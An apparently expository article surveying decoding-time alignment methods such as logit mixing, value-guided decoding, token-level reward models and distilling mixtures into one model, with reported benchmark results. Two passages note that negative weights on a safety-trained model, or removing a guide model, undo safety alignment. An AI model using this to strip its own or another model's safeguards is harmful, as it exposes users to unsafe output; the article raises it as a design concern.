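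### One formula for four methods

DExperts, proxy-tuning, DeRa and MOD all use the same calculation with different models in each position. The program samples from the softmax of

base logits + α₁ · (expert₁ − anti-expert₁) + α₂ · (expert₂ − anti-expert₂) + …

where the names in brackets stand for those models' logits.

| Method | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Any model | Trained on wanted text | Trained on unwanted text | α |
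| Proxy-tuning | Large untuned model | Small tuned model | Small untuned model | 1 |
| DeRa | Reference model | Aligned model | Reference model | λ |
| MOD | Reference model | One aligned model per objective | Reference model | Weights that sum to 1 |

For DeRa, the formula gives reference + λ · (aligned − reference), which is the rule above, rearranged. For MOD, the weights sum to 1, so the reference logits cancel out and the program doesn't need to run the reference model.

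Shi and colleagues also derive a method in which several small aligned models steer one large base model toward a mix of objectives. The theory behind it is weaker than for DeRa and MOD, where the base and the anti-expert are the same model and the result follows from the algebra as long as training reached its optimum. When the base is larger than the anti-expert, as in proxy-tuning, the result also depends on small and large models learning similar changes, which they do only partly.

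### Do the settings control behavior?

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the usual test case because they conflict. If someone asks how to steal a neighbor's guitars, a more helpful answer is a more harmful one. In their work on emulated fine-tuning, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to train two versions of Llama-2 7B, one only on helpfulness comparisons and the other only on harmlessness comparisons. They then varied the weight on each model from 0 to 1 and had GPT-4 rate how helpful the answers were and count how many were harmful.

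The results formed a smooth trade-off curve, in which each gain in helpfulness somewhat reduced harmlessness. Adding the same two 7-billion-parameter signals to the 70-billion base model improved the whole curve, so users could get more helpful answers at the same rate of harm. This is good evidence that the weights work in the simplest case, where both models come from the same reference and the same training method. The evidence depends on GPT-4's ratings, though, and a weight of 0.5 may not fall in the middle of the curve, even if the curve is smooth.

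The strength of a single signal also involves trade-offs. In the proxy-tuning study, Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness rose steadily with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They suggest that some tuning helps a model address the question, while more makes it decline to answer.

Refusals probably explain little of the rise in truthful answers, even though this test counts a refusal as truthful. Steering Llama-2 13B at α = 1 raised its share of truthful answers from 56.9% to 90.5%, and 91.4% of its answers were still informative. Even so, a user who most wants an answer would choose a different α from one who most wants to avoid false answers.

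The weights can also be negative. Shi and colleagues trained two versions of Alpaca-7B, one to give better answers and one to give safer ones, and then gave the safer model a negative weight while keeping the sum of the weights at 1. As the weights on the two models went from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the average harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, while the helpfulness score stayed between 7.3 and 8.7. Anyone who can set the weights can therefore use a safety-trained model to make another model less safe, without training an unsafe one.

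### Equal weights, unequal results

Shi and colleagues' most ambitious experiment mixed three models from the Tülu 2 family. One was a 7-billion-parameter model trained for programming with supervised fine-tuning. The other two were 13-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, one for safety and one for the general quality of its answers. The tests measured performance on difficult reasoning problems (BBH) and grade-school math (GSM), the percentage of toxic responses to hateful prompts (ToxiGen), and the percentage of programming problems solved at the first attempt (Codex). Lower scores are better only for ToxiGen.

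| Model or weights (code, safety, quality) | Codex | BBH | GSM | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, 7B | 41.7 | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 |
| Safety model, 13B | 26.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 |
| Quality model, 13B | 27.4 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 |

Shi and colleagues emphasize the result in the bottom row. With three-quarters of the weight on the code model, the mixture did slightly better at programming than the code model alone, did better at reasoning than any of the three models, and produced almost no toxic text. They report improvements over the code model of 7.9% to 33.3% on the other three tests. The 33.3% gain was on math, but both 13-billion-parameter models did better than the mixture on that test.

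The near-equal mix solved 21.95% of the programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone, though their scores average about 32%. The test has only 164 problems, so the near-equal mix's gap of about seven problems behind the safety model could be partly luck, as could the best mixture's lead of about six over the code model. The near-equal mix trailed the code model by about 32 problems, which is too many to attribute to luck.

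Shi and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it may happen because code has to be consistent. Three models could each write a working program with different variable names or a different order of steps, and mixing their logits at every token could produce a program that follows none of the three consistently. Solutions to reasoning problems can be worded in many acceptable ways, which may be why the same mix did so well on BBH.

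The experiment also falls outside MOD's theory, which assumes that all the models started from the same reference. That can't be true of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The reference models don't cancel, so changing the weights also changes how much the mixture depends on a smaller model's pretraining. A better-controlled experiment might show a closer relation between weights and scores.

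Someone who cares equally about code, safety and general quality would naturally give each model a third of the weight, but in these results that mix is worse at programming than any of the three models alone. This is a reason to be careful with Shi and colleagues' statement that the weights should intuitively reflect what users care about. A weight is an exponent on a model's probabilities, so a third of the weight doesn't necessarily keep a third of the skill.

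Even when every assumption holds, how much a reward counts depends on its model's β as well as its weight. If a developer trained the safety model with a β of 0.05 and the helpfulness model with a β of 0.1, equal weights would count each point of safety reward twice as heavily as each point of helpfulness reward. Points from different reward models may not be comparable either, since one model's scores might range from −10 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1. The Tülu code model's training didn't use an explicit reward, so its weight has no obvious unit.

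A developer who wants to offer users a choice would do better to measure the results at many settings and let users choose by result. Users can understand "solves 45% of the programming problems, with toxic answers to 0.6% of hateful prompts" more easily than "0.75, 0.10, 0.15". Measuring takes little compute compared with training, because the models already exist.

### Finding the weights

Searching for good weights on a set of test prompts works only if later prompts resemble the test prompts. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* and propose a method that needs no weights from the user and protects whichever objective is doing worst.

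Their program drafts 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. For each objective, a trained network predicts the reward the finished response would get after each continuation. The program starts with equal weights and shifts weight toward objectives with low predicted rewards. It then keeps the continuation with the highest weighted score and repeats this for the next 16 tokens. One parameter controls how far the weights move. At low values they stay nearly equal, and at high values almost all the weight goes to one objective.

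On a test with five objectives, equal weights improved the other scores at the expense of safety, the lowest score. Son and colleagues' method raised the safety score instead. The advantage looked smaller when they had GPT-4o rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately and counted how often a response's lower rating beat the lower rating of the unsteered model's response. Their method won 59.1% of these comparisons and equal weights 57.6%. Both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew toward ten.

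Protecting the lowest-scoring objective is a sensible default for safety, where a very low score is unacceptable however good the others are. But finding that objective still requires comparing scores from different reward models, whose units may differ, and rescaling one model's scores can change which objective is lowest.

Another approach is to infer the weights from a user's choices between pairs of answers, because people often find it easier to choose than to describe what they like. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weights from 50 to 100 such choices without training a model. It starts with about 40 attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical", and turns each one into a prompt. The plain prompt tells a small model that it is an AI assistant, and the "emotional" prompt tells it that it is an emotional AI assistant. A response's score for "emotional"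 is the change in its log-probability when the emotional prompt replaces the plain one, and a response with a positive score counts as emotional.

For each attribute, the program subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score in every comparison, then adds up the gaps. The weights are these totals, rescaled so that their squares sum to 1. If the only attributes are "concise" and "emotional", with totals of 3 and −4, the weights are 0.6 and −0.8. The program keeps the few attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, and steers with the formula from the table above. The small model with an attribute prompt is the expert, and the same model with the plain prompt is the anti-expert.

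The estimated weights can make sense to a reader. One person in the data said they used language models only to learn a language. In the weights estimated from their choices, "concise" scored highest, at 1.46, while "old-fashioned", "exclamatory" and "proverb" scored between −1.09 and −1.19.

With 100 comparisons per simulated user, steered answers beat the same model's ordinary answers 61% to 63% of the time, while the best alternative won 55% or 56%. GPT-4 made the choices for invented personas, and GPT-4 or a reward model trained on its choices judged the results. Kim and colleagues also tested their method on six real people. It predicted their recorded choices much better than conventional reward models, which did little better than chance. But nobody asked the six whether they liked the steered answers, so there is stronger evidence that the method can infer people's preferences than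 that it can satisfy them.

*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes a small set of extra weights for each user, then steers with the difference between the personalized model's outputs and the original's. The method doesn't need a list of attributes, so it can pick up preferences nobody thought to list. However, it requires a training run for every user, which training one model per objective was supposed to avoid.

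All of these personal methods have trouble when a person's preferences change. Someone might like short answers about cooking and long ones about a diagnosis, and weights averaged over both kinds of question would fit neither. *EXACT* (2026) reports that users' preferences shift between prompts and topics. Its method, which also learns attributes from pairs of answers, had its clearest advantage over other decoding-time methods when the prompts were most varied.

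## Guiding a frozen model with a value function

Most of the methods described so far need a trained expert for each objective, because they steer using the difference between two sets of logits. Son and colleagues' method was an exception, choosing among draft continuations using a network's predictions of the final reward. A developer can train such a network without first training a language model on the reward. The reward can be anything that a program can compute on a finished response, such as the score from a model of human preferences, the output of a toxicity classifier or the number of words.

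The best argument for this approach is that the scorer is separate from the base model, so a developer can train it once, attach it to several base models, keep it when a new base model arrives and combine it with scorers for other objectives. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) also argue that users can supply their own rewards at decoding time, whereas alignment training relies on the developer's view of which principles should apply to everyone. They tried rewards ranging from simple rules about keywords and length to measures of harmlessness. They found that this kind of search also improves models that have already had RLHF, so a developer can use both.

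### Predicting the final reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, worked out the theory. In their setup a response earns its reward only when it is complete, so a partial response has no reward of its own. It does have a value, which is the average reward it would end up with if the reference model wrote the rest:

V(x, partial response) = average of r(x, y) over the reference model's completions

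Suppose the reward is 1 for a positive film review and 0 for a negative one, and the review so far reads "The ending was". If the next token is "not", the reference model might complete the review with praise (such as "not bad at all") 30% of the time and a complaint 70% of the time. The value after "not" is then 0.3.

To choose the next token, Mudgal and colleagues pose the RLHF problem again on a smaller scale. They look for the distribution over next tokens that maximizes the average value minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The problem has the same form as before, so it has the same kind of solution:

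π(token) ∝ π_ref(token) · exp(V / β)

Here V is the value of the text including that token. The program adds V/β to each token's logit. Mudgal and colleagues write λ in place of 1/β, so a larger λ means stronger steering, and λ = 0 gives the reference model. This table continues the film review example with invented numbers and β = 0.5.

| Next token | Reference | Value | exp(V/β) | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
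| perfect | 0.20 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.41 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.31 |

"Perfect" becomes more likely than "not", but "not" keeps almost a third of the probability because the reference model gives it a high probability and some of its continuations are fine. The average value of the next token rises from 0.48 to 0.60.

The formula solves Mudgal and colleagues' tokenwise problem exactly, but they note that this problem is more restrictive than the one RLHF solves over whole responses. The values are also based on the assumption that the reference model will write the rest of the response, but the steered model will write it. A developer could reduce that mismatch by sampling responses from the steered model, retraining the scorer on them and repeating.

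### Two ways to train the scorer

Computing a value exactly would mean averaging over every possible continuation, so Mudgal and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it. They call the network a prefix scorer because it scores the beginning of a response.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) introduced one way to train the value function. It starts from Bayes' rule, which implies that the probability of a token, given that the finished text will meet some constraint, is proportional to the token's ordinary probability times the chance that text continuing from it will meet the constraint. Mudgal and colleagues adapt the idea to any reward. They sample a complete response from the base model, compute its reward, and train the value function with squared error to predict that reward from every prefix of the response.

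Any single target can be badly wrong. If a review that begins "The ending was" turns out positive, this prefix gets a target of 1, although its value is 0.48. But the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the targets, so with enough samples the errors cancel. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss computed with the true values. At a stationary point, small changes to the network no longer help, but it needn't be the best possible network. The proof requires the responses to come from the base model, because responses from another source would teach the scorer how that source tends to finish.

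The other way, CD-Q, is Mudgal and colleagues' own. It uses the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For "The ending was", that is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.48. The training program computes this average from the scorer's current predictions and uses it as the target for the prefix. The target comes from the actual reward only at the end of a response. Most targets are therefore wrong early in training, but the predictions near the end of responses improve first, and the improvement spreads backward to earlier tokens.

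CD-Q can learn from any collection of responses with rewards attached, even if the base model didn't generate them, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities during training. Its targets also vary less than FUDGE's, since each one averages over all possible next tokens instead of depending on how one response ended. When Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished responses, FUDGE's predictions were much noisier.

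### Choosing tokens or choosing blocks

Mudgal and colleagues use the trained scorer in two ways. The first, tokenwise control, applies the formula directly. At each step, the base model gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the scorer gives a value for each. The program multiplies the values by the chosen weight, adds them to the logits, and samples the next token.

Like Son and colleagues' program, blockwise control selects among drafts without changing the base model's probabilities. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. If M exceeds the length of the response, this becomes best-of-K, a simple and strong method that draws K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

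Blockwise control needs fewer candidates at a time than best-of-K to reach the same upper limit on KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-K, that limit is log K − (K − 1)/K. For blockwise control, Mudgal and colleagues multiply it by the number of blocks. Choosing once among 50 complete responses and choosing among six candidates in each of three blocks both give a limit of about 2.9, but the blockwise method generates about an eighth as much text. The limit describes only how far selection can move the output. Whether the responses improve depends on the scorer, which has to judge unfinished text in blockwise control, while best-of-K can apply the reward model to complete responses.

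### What one scorer can do

Mudgal and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM 2 models, using the smallest, PaLM 2-XXS, as both the base model and the starting point for the scorer. In their cleanest experiment, the reward was response length, which a program can measure without error. On Reddit conversations, blockwise control with CD-Q and K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with K = 50, roughly as expected from the formula. Blockwise control with the FUDGE scorer did much worse, which they attribute to its noisier predictions.

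Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness was harder. Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences and the scorers to predict its rewards, then had a larger PaLM 2 model compare the steered responses with ordinary ones. Tokenwise control didn't help much, while blockwise control helped substantially with either scorer but didn't match best-of-K. The same was true of blockwise CD-Q on summaries.

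The scorers' accuracy may explain part of the shortfall. On test pairs of complete responses that people had compared, the reward model picked the preferred one 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and FUDGE 62.9%. Guessing would get 50%, so the scorers' advantage over chance was a little over 60% of the reward model's. Scoring complete responses is also the easiest version of their task, since the value of a complete response is its reward. The scorers did no better on training pairs than on test pairs, so overfitting doesn't explain their lower accuracy. Mudgal and colleagues think the noisy training data is responsible and suggest better training methods as future work.

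The experiments on reuse were more encouraging. When Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, the responses also got longer. Without further training, they added a length score with a negative weight, which kept the length about the same but reduced the gain in helpfulness and harmlessness.

The study also used scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS to steer larger models they had not been trained with. The length scorer on PaLM 2-S and the helpfulness and harmlessness scorer on PaLM 2-XS both did about as well as best-of-K. This is the study's best evidence that a scorer can be reused across models, although all the models come from one family. *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* reports a similar result for image captions, where a value model trained only with one 7-billion-parameter model also guided stronger models.

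A scorer can also improve a model that has already had alignment training. Mudgal and colleagues applied their scorer, again without retraining it, to a version of PaLM 2-XXS trained with DPO. With K = 8, the combination gave about the same trade-off between quality and KL divergence as steering the original model with K = 32. On this DPO model at K = 4, blockwise control and best-of-K performed about equally, so the large saving seen with response length doesn't carry over to every task.

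Longer blocks also gave better results on helpfulness and harmlessness, up to 32 tokens, the longest length tested. This is probably because one token rarely determines how good a response will be, so the true values of two candidate tokens are close together and a noisy scorer often ranks them wrongly. After 32 tokens, the candidates have diverged more, so the same amount of noise causes fewer ranking errors.

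### Scoring candidate tokens with a reward model

Several other methods also score individual tokens but get their scores differently. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) fine-tunes GPT-2 small, a very small language model, on texts labeled with how much of some attribute they have. Like a FUDGE scorer, the resulting reward model learns to predict the final label from every prefix. At each step, the program takes the k most likely tokens, uses the reward model to score the text with each one added, and adjusts their probabilities according to the scores. The reward model processes text only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change its internal results for the earlier text. The program can store those results and process just the new token.

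The training texts don't come from the base model, so the predictions describe how texts in the dataset tend to turn out. Mudgal and colleagues argue that these predictions may differ from the values for a particular base model. But the reward model isn't tied to any base model and needs only a labeled dataset.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses a reward model in the same position. At each step, it takes the k most likely tokens from the base model and uses the reward model to score the text so far plus each candidate. It adds this score, multiplied by a weight, to the candidate's logit. The greedy version picks the token with the highest total. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses ARGS as a comparison, sets k to 25 and the weight to 0.5 or 1.

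In one test, Khanov and colleagues report a 19.56% higher average reward than greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the steered response better than or tied with the greedy one 64.33% of the time. A higher reward is expected from a method that selects for reward, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence that people would notice an improvement. A reward model trained only on finished responses may also misjudge unfinished ones.

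In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) return to learning values from the base model's own responses. They argue that reinforcement learning is difficult because PPO trains the value function alongside the language model, so the value function's target shifts as the model changes in response to it. Freezing the language model fixes the target and makes training more stable. They report results comparable to best-of-128 with less computation during generation. Their method doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it can also adapt models available only through an API, such as ChatGPT.

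### Small language models as scorers

Training a value function may be unnecessary if a small model already exists in tuned and untuned versions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, start from the implicit reward. Because it is a sum over tokens, a program can also compute it for a partial response. Building on earlier work by Rafailov and others, they show that for an optimally trained model this sum tracks a difference between two values:

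log [π_aligned(partial response | x) / π_ref(partial response | x)] ∝ V*(x, partial response) − V*(x)

V* is the expected reward if the small aligned model, rather than the reference model, writes the rest of the response. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking of candidates. The sum of the logit differences that proxy-tuning applies at each token therefore also predicts how good the finished response will be.

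Zhou and colleagues use this prediction to choose among chunks of text. Their search keeps W partial responses. At each step, the large model extends each one with K different chunks of L tokens, the small models score all W × K results, and the search keeps the best W. With W = 1, this is Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise control with a different scorer. With a larger W, a response that scores lower than others early on can stay in the search and overtake them later.

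The benefit of keeping several partial responses depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL with a pair of GPT-2 models about a twelfth of its size, and scored the results with the reward model that had generated the small models' training data. On summaries, the average reward was −0.20 when they extended one partial response in 16 ways at each step. It rose to 1.01 when they extended eight partial responses in two ways each, which gives the same number of candidates. For positive film reviews, keeping only one or two partial responses worked best. A review's tone is probably clear from its first few words, while a summary's quality depends on what it eventually includes.

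The same contrast appeared when they compared searching with adding the logit difference at every token. Adding the difference at the best strength worked better for positive reviews, but searching was clearly better for summaries.

Searching over chunks also lets the large and small models use different vocabularies. Adding two models' logits requires a shared vocabulary, because the numbers being added have to refer to the same token. Zhou and colleagues' small models score finished chunks as text, so they can split the text into tokens in their own way. The large model only has to produce text, so the method also works on closed models.

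They tested it on everyday requests with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against its own. They reported the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The guide was Zephyr-7b paired with its untuned version. On its own, Zephyr-7b won only about 10% of comparisons.

| Large model | Win rate before | Win rate after |
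|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The gains are small, between 3 and 4.5 points, but they barely shrink as the large model gets better. A guide with a 10% win rate still improves a model with a 34% win rate, so it must give high scores to some good answers that it couldn't have generated. Adding the logit difference at every token, or using it to choose among complete responses, mostly gave results between those of the guide and the large model.

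In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024), Liu, Zhou and several of the same colleagues then compared this kind of scorer with a trained one. They called the log ratio an implicit value function and a FUDGE scorer an explicit one, and tested both on tokens and on chunks. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 when both scorers came from Llama-2 7B and the same preference data. For chunks, W and K were 2 and L was 30. The last column shows their proposed method, which uses the implicit scorer to adjust each token and the explicit one to choose among chunks.

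| Model | Unsteered | Implicit, tokens | Implicit, chunks | Explicit, chunks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 16.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 31.6 | 30.0 |

Choosing among chunks with the explicit scorer accounts for most of the improvement. Adjusting tokens as well helped both Llama models but slightly hurt Mistral and Mixtral, possibly because the guides are Llama models. With another pair of guides, using both methods raised Mistral from 19.5 to 26.5 and Mixtral from 25.6 to 33.8. The explicit scorer alone reached 27.5 and 32.5, so running two small models at every token added little there.

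The explicit scorer did badly when Liu and colleagues used it on single tokens. They didn't measure win rates for this version, but a separate reward model's average score for Mistral's responses fell from 2.05 to −8.01 with one scorer and to −0.85 with the other. The Llama-2 models hardly changed. Mudgal and colleagues found a similar problem with tokenwise control on helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a real weakness in the case for these scorers, because the exact theory is about tokens, but on most of these tasks the scorers work much better on chunks. Liu and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for the difference.

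### Training a scorer to rate tokens

A scorer might do better on tokens if its training were designed for them. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build a reward model with the structure of a language model, which they call an autoregressive reward model. It outputs a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the reward for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

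r(x, y) = sum over t of log π_r(y_t | x, y_before t)

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs. Training requires only that preferred responses get higher total scores than rejected ones. During generation, the program multiplies the reward model's log-probabilities by a strength setting and adds them to the base model's. One pass through the reward model scores the entire vocabulary, whereas ARGS has to evaluate each candidate separately.

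The result is a product of experts without an anti-expert, because GenARM's training treats log-probabilities as the reward, rather than a log ratio as in DPO.

GenARM can combine objectives by training a reward model for each and adding their scores, weighted as the user specifies. PARM instead trains a single reward model and uses the user's weights to mix parts of its parameters. *UniARM* (2026) continues this work toward one reward model for all objectives.

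*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training doesn't teach a model which tokens matter. Suppose a preferred response needs a total score five points higher than a rejected one, and the two differ in 50 words. The training objective is satisfied equally well if one decisive word gets all five points or if each of the 50 words gets a tenth of a point. Words such as "and" and "the" can then receive high scores just because they appeared in preferred responses, which dilutes the signal from the words that made the difference.

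They solve this by first finding the important tokens. They run the large model on existing preferred and rejected responses with two different prompts. One asks for helpful, accurate and polite answers, and the other asks for less helpful answers that leave out critical information. If a token's log-probability differs greatly between the prompts, the token probably matters to the answer's quality. They divide each token's difference by the average for the response and apply tanh, which limits the result to between 0 and 1. With the function's scale set to 1, a token with twice the average difference scores 0.96 and one with a tenth of the average scores 0.10. Tokens that score below a threshold get no reward. The others get their score as a positive reward if people preferred the response and as a negative reward if people rejected it.

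The reward's sign depends only on whether the whole response was preferred, so a helpful phrase in a rejected answer gets a negative reward even if people rejected the answer for something else. Averaging over many responses should reduce this apparent flaw, since helpful phrases ought to be more common in preferred answers, but Shen and colleagues don't isolate its effect.

A smaller model, the "doctor", then learns from these rewards. Its training method is adapted from generative flow networks, which assign each partial result an amount of flow, like water dividing among branching pipes. The flow of each response prefix depends on the rewards of its tokens and on a learned value. The doctor's probability of extending one prefix to a longer one should equal the longer prefix's flow divided by the shorter one's. The doctor is trained to satisfy this for every stretch of every response. A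 response of 100 tokens contains 5,050 stretches, so it provides far more training signals than a single preference between two responses. Another term in the training objective pushes the value of a better next token above that of a worse one. During generation, the doctor's log-probabilities steer the large model in the same way as GenARM's.

Shen and colleagues tested LLMdoctor on 300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 7-billion-parameter LaMA as the base model and GPT-4o as the judge. Counting ties as half a win, LLMdoctor won 76.0% of comparisons with ARGS, 62.1% with GenARM and 61.0% with a DPO-trained version of the same base model. In a test on 805 prompts, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model guided by a 7-billion-parameter doctor model won 82.5% of comparisons with a fixed 7-billion-parameter model. A DPO-trained Tülu 2 of the same size won 82.0%,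 and the half-point difference is well within chance.

Removing parts of the method shows where the improvement comes from.

| Version | Score against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 61.0 |
| Without the value term | 58.2 |
| Without the threshold for unimportant tokens | 56.6 |
| Without training on every stretch | 53.2 |
| Without flow-based rewards | 52.8 |

GenARM scores 52.3 on the same comparison. Rewarding only the important tokens adds about four points, which supports Shen and colleagues' criticism of GenARM, but the flow-based training adds about twice as much. It also keeps responses varied. Without the flow-based rewards, their measure of diversity fell from 0.47 to 0.25. These numbers all come from one research group and one judge, so it is still uncertain how much the method improves on GenARM.

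Shen and colleagues also argue that guides such as GenARM's limit the large model's performance, because it ends up imitating the small guide. That would happen at very high guidance strengths, when the guide's scores far outweigh the base model's logits. At moderate strengths the base model still contributes, and results from weak-to-strong search show that a poor guide can improve a much better model if it only chooses among chunks that the better model wrote.

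## The case for keeping alignment in the weights

All the methods described so far run a second model or a scorer whenever the main model is in use. A developer can instead use logit mixing only to decide what to train, then train a single model and serve it alone.

The obvious reason to keep alignment in the weights is to save compute, since only one model has to run for each token instead of every model in a mixture. Ordinary serving software is also built for one model that produces one set of logits.

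Safety may be the better reason to keep alignment in the weights, because the alignment in a mixture disappears when the guide stops running. For example, proxy-tuning stopped Llama-2 70B from giving toxic responses to hateful prompts, but those responses return when anyone runs the large model without its guide. Users who control the guidance strength can also reduce it or make it negative. A developer who serves one trained model has only one behavior to test and doesn't need to protect a strength setting.

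### Sweep first, then retrain

Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to guide retraining. A developer mixes one aligned model with the reference model at many values of λ and compares the results on validation prompts. They then retrain only at the promising values, with a KL penalty of β/λ, and serve the retrained model. Trying eleven strengths and keeping one takes about two training runs instead of eleven.

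They tried this on Zephyr-7b, sweeping λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The sweep suggested a λ of 0.5 for uses that involve math, so they retrained the model with a β of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, but it did better at math, which gave it a higher average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks.

Logit mixing can be approximate here because it only has to identify a good β, and testing the retrained model will reveal a bad choice. However, retraining at one value can't show whether a value rejected in the sweep would have been better.

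### Distilling the mixture into one model

Retraining repeats the whole alignment run, which can take a great deal of compute for reasoning models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that replicating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours.

Their alternative is to train a model to imitate the mixture, which is a form of distillation. They start with a copy of the reference model. At each token of a training text, they mix the reference and aligned models' logits using DeRa's formula, then adjust the copy to reduce the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and the mixed one. After training, the copy generates text without the other two models.

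The reference model was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The aligned model was DeepScaleR, a version of the reference trained for another 3,800 GPU-hours, which solves more math problems with shorter reasoning. Distillation took 200 steps of 16 examples each. In this table, the three test columns show the average percentage correct over eight attempts per problem, and the last column shows how many fewer tokens each model used than the reference.

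| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 33.9 |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17.4 |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37.5 |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42.1 |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 50.8 |
| λ = 2, one further round | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 54.6 |
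| λ = 2, two further rounds | 14.6 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 60.5 |

In the last two rows, the distilled model replaces the aligned model in the mixture, and a new copy of the reference model learns from that mixture.

Zhu and colleagues emphasize the 54.6% saving, which they say comes without any loss in performance. That is roughly true compared with the reference, but the same model is about eight points worse than DeepScaleR on AIME 2024. The λ = 1.5 model is more impressive. It matched or beat DeepScaleR on all three tests with fewer tokens, although its lead on AIME 2024 comes from only nine of 240 attempts. The table has no scores for the live mixture at the same settings, so it's unclear how much performance is lost in distillation.

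A student model can also learn from the mixture on responses that it writes itself. In this approach, called on-policy distillation, training brings the student's probabilities on its own responses closer to a teacher's. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is the RLHF problem again, with β = 1 and the log ratio of the teacher to the reference model as the reward. If they multiply that reward by λ, the best student satisfies

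log π_student = λ · log π_teacher + (1 − λ) · log π_ref

apart from the usual rescaling. This is DeRa's geometric mixture, now as the target of a training run. With λ above 1, Yang and colleagues distilled several specialist versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into one student that outperformed all of the specialists. Ordinary distillation and a method that extrapolates the weights did not manage this.

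Large labs already combine specialists into a single model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with on-policy distillation from several teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for human preferences. Each has 250 billion parameters, too many for all twelve to fit on the accelerators at once, so the training program loads them one at a time.

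That works because each task has a single teacher. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes an alignment expert and an agentic expert that teach different kinds of tasks. These labs aren't distilling a logit mixture, so their success is evidence for serving one model but not for training it that way.

### An adjustable layer inside one model

After distillation, λ can no longer be changed. To keep it adjustable, Zhu and colleagues copy the model's bottom layer, insert the copy before the original layers, and set its initial weights so that it passes its input through unchanged. Alignment training updates only this added layer. To generate text, the program runs the input through the network with and without the added layer, then mixes the two sets of logits using λ.

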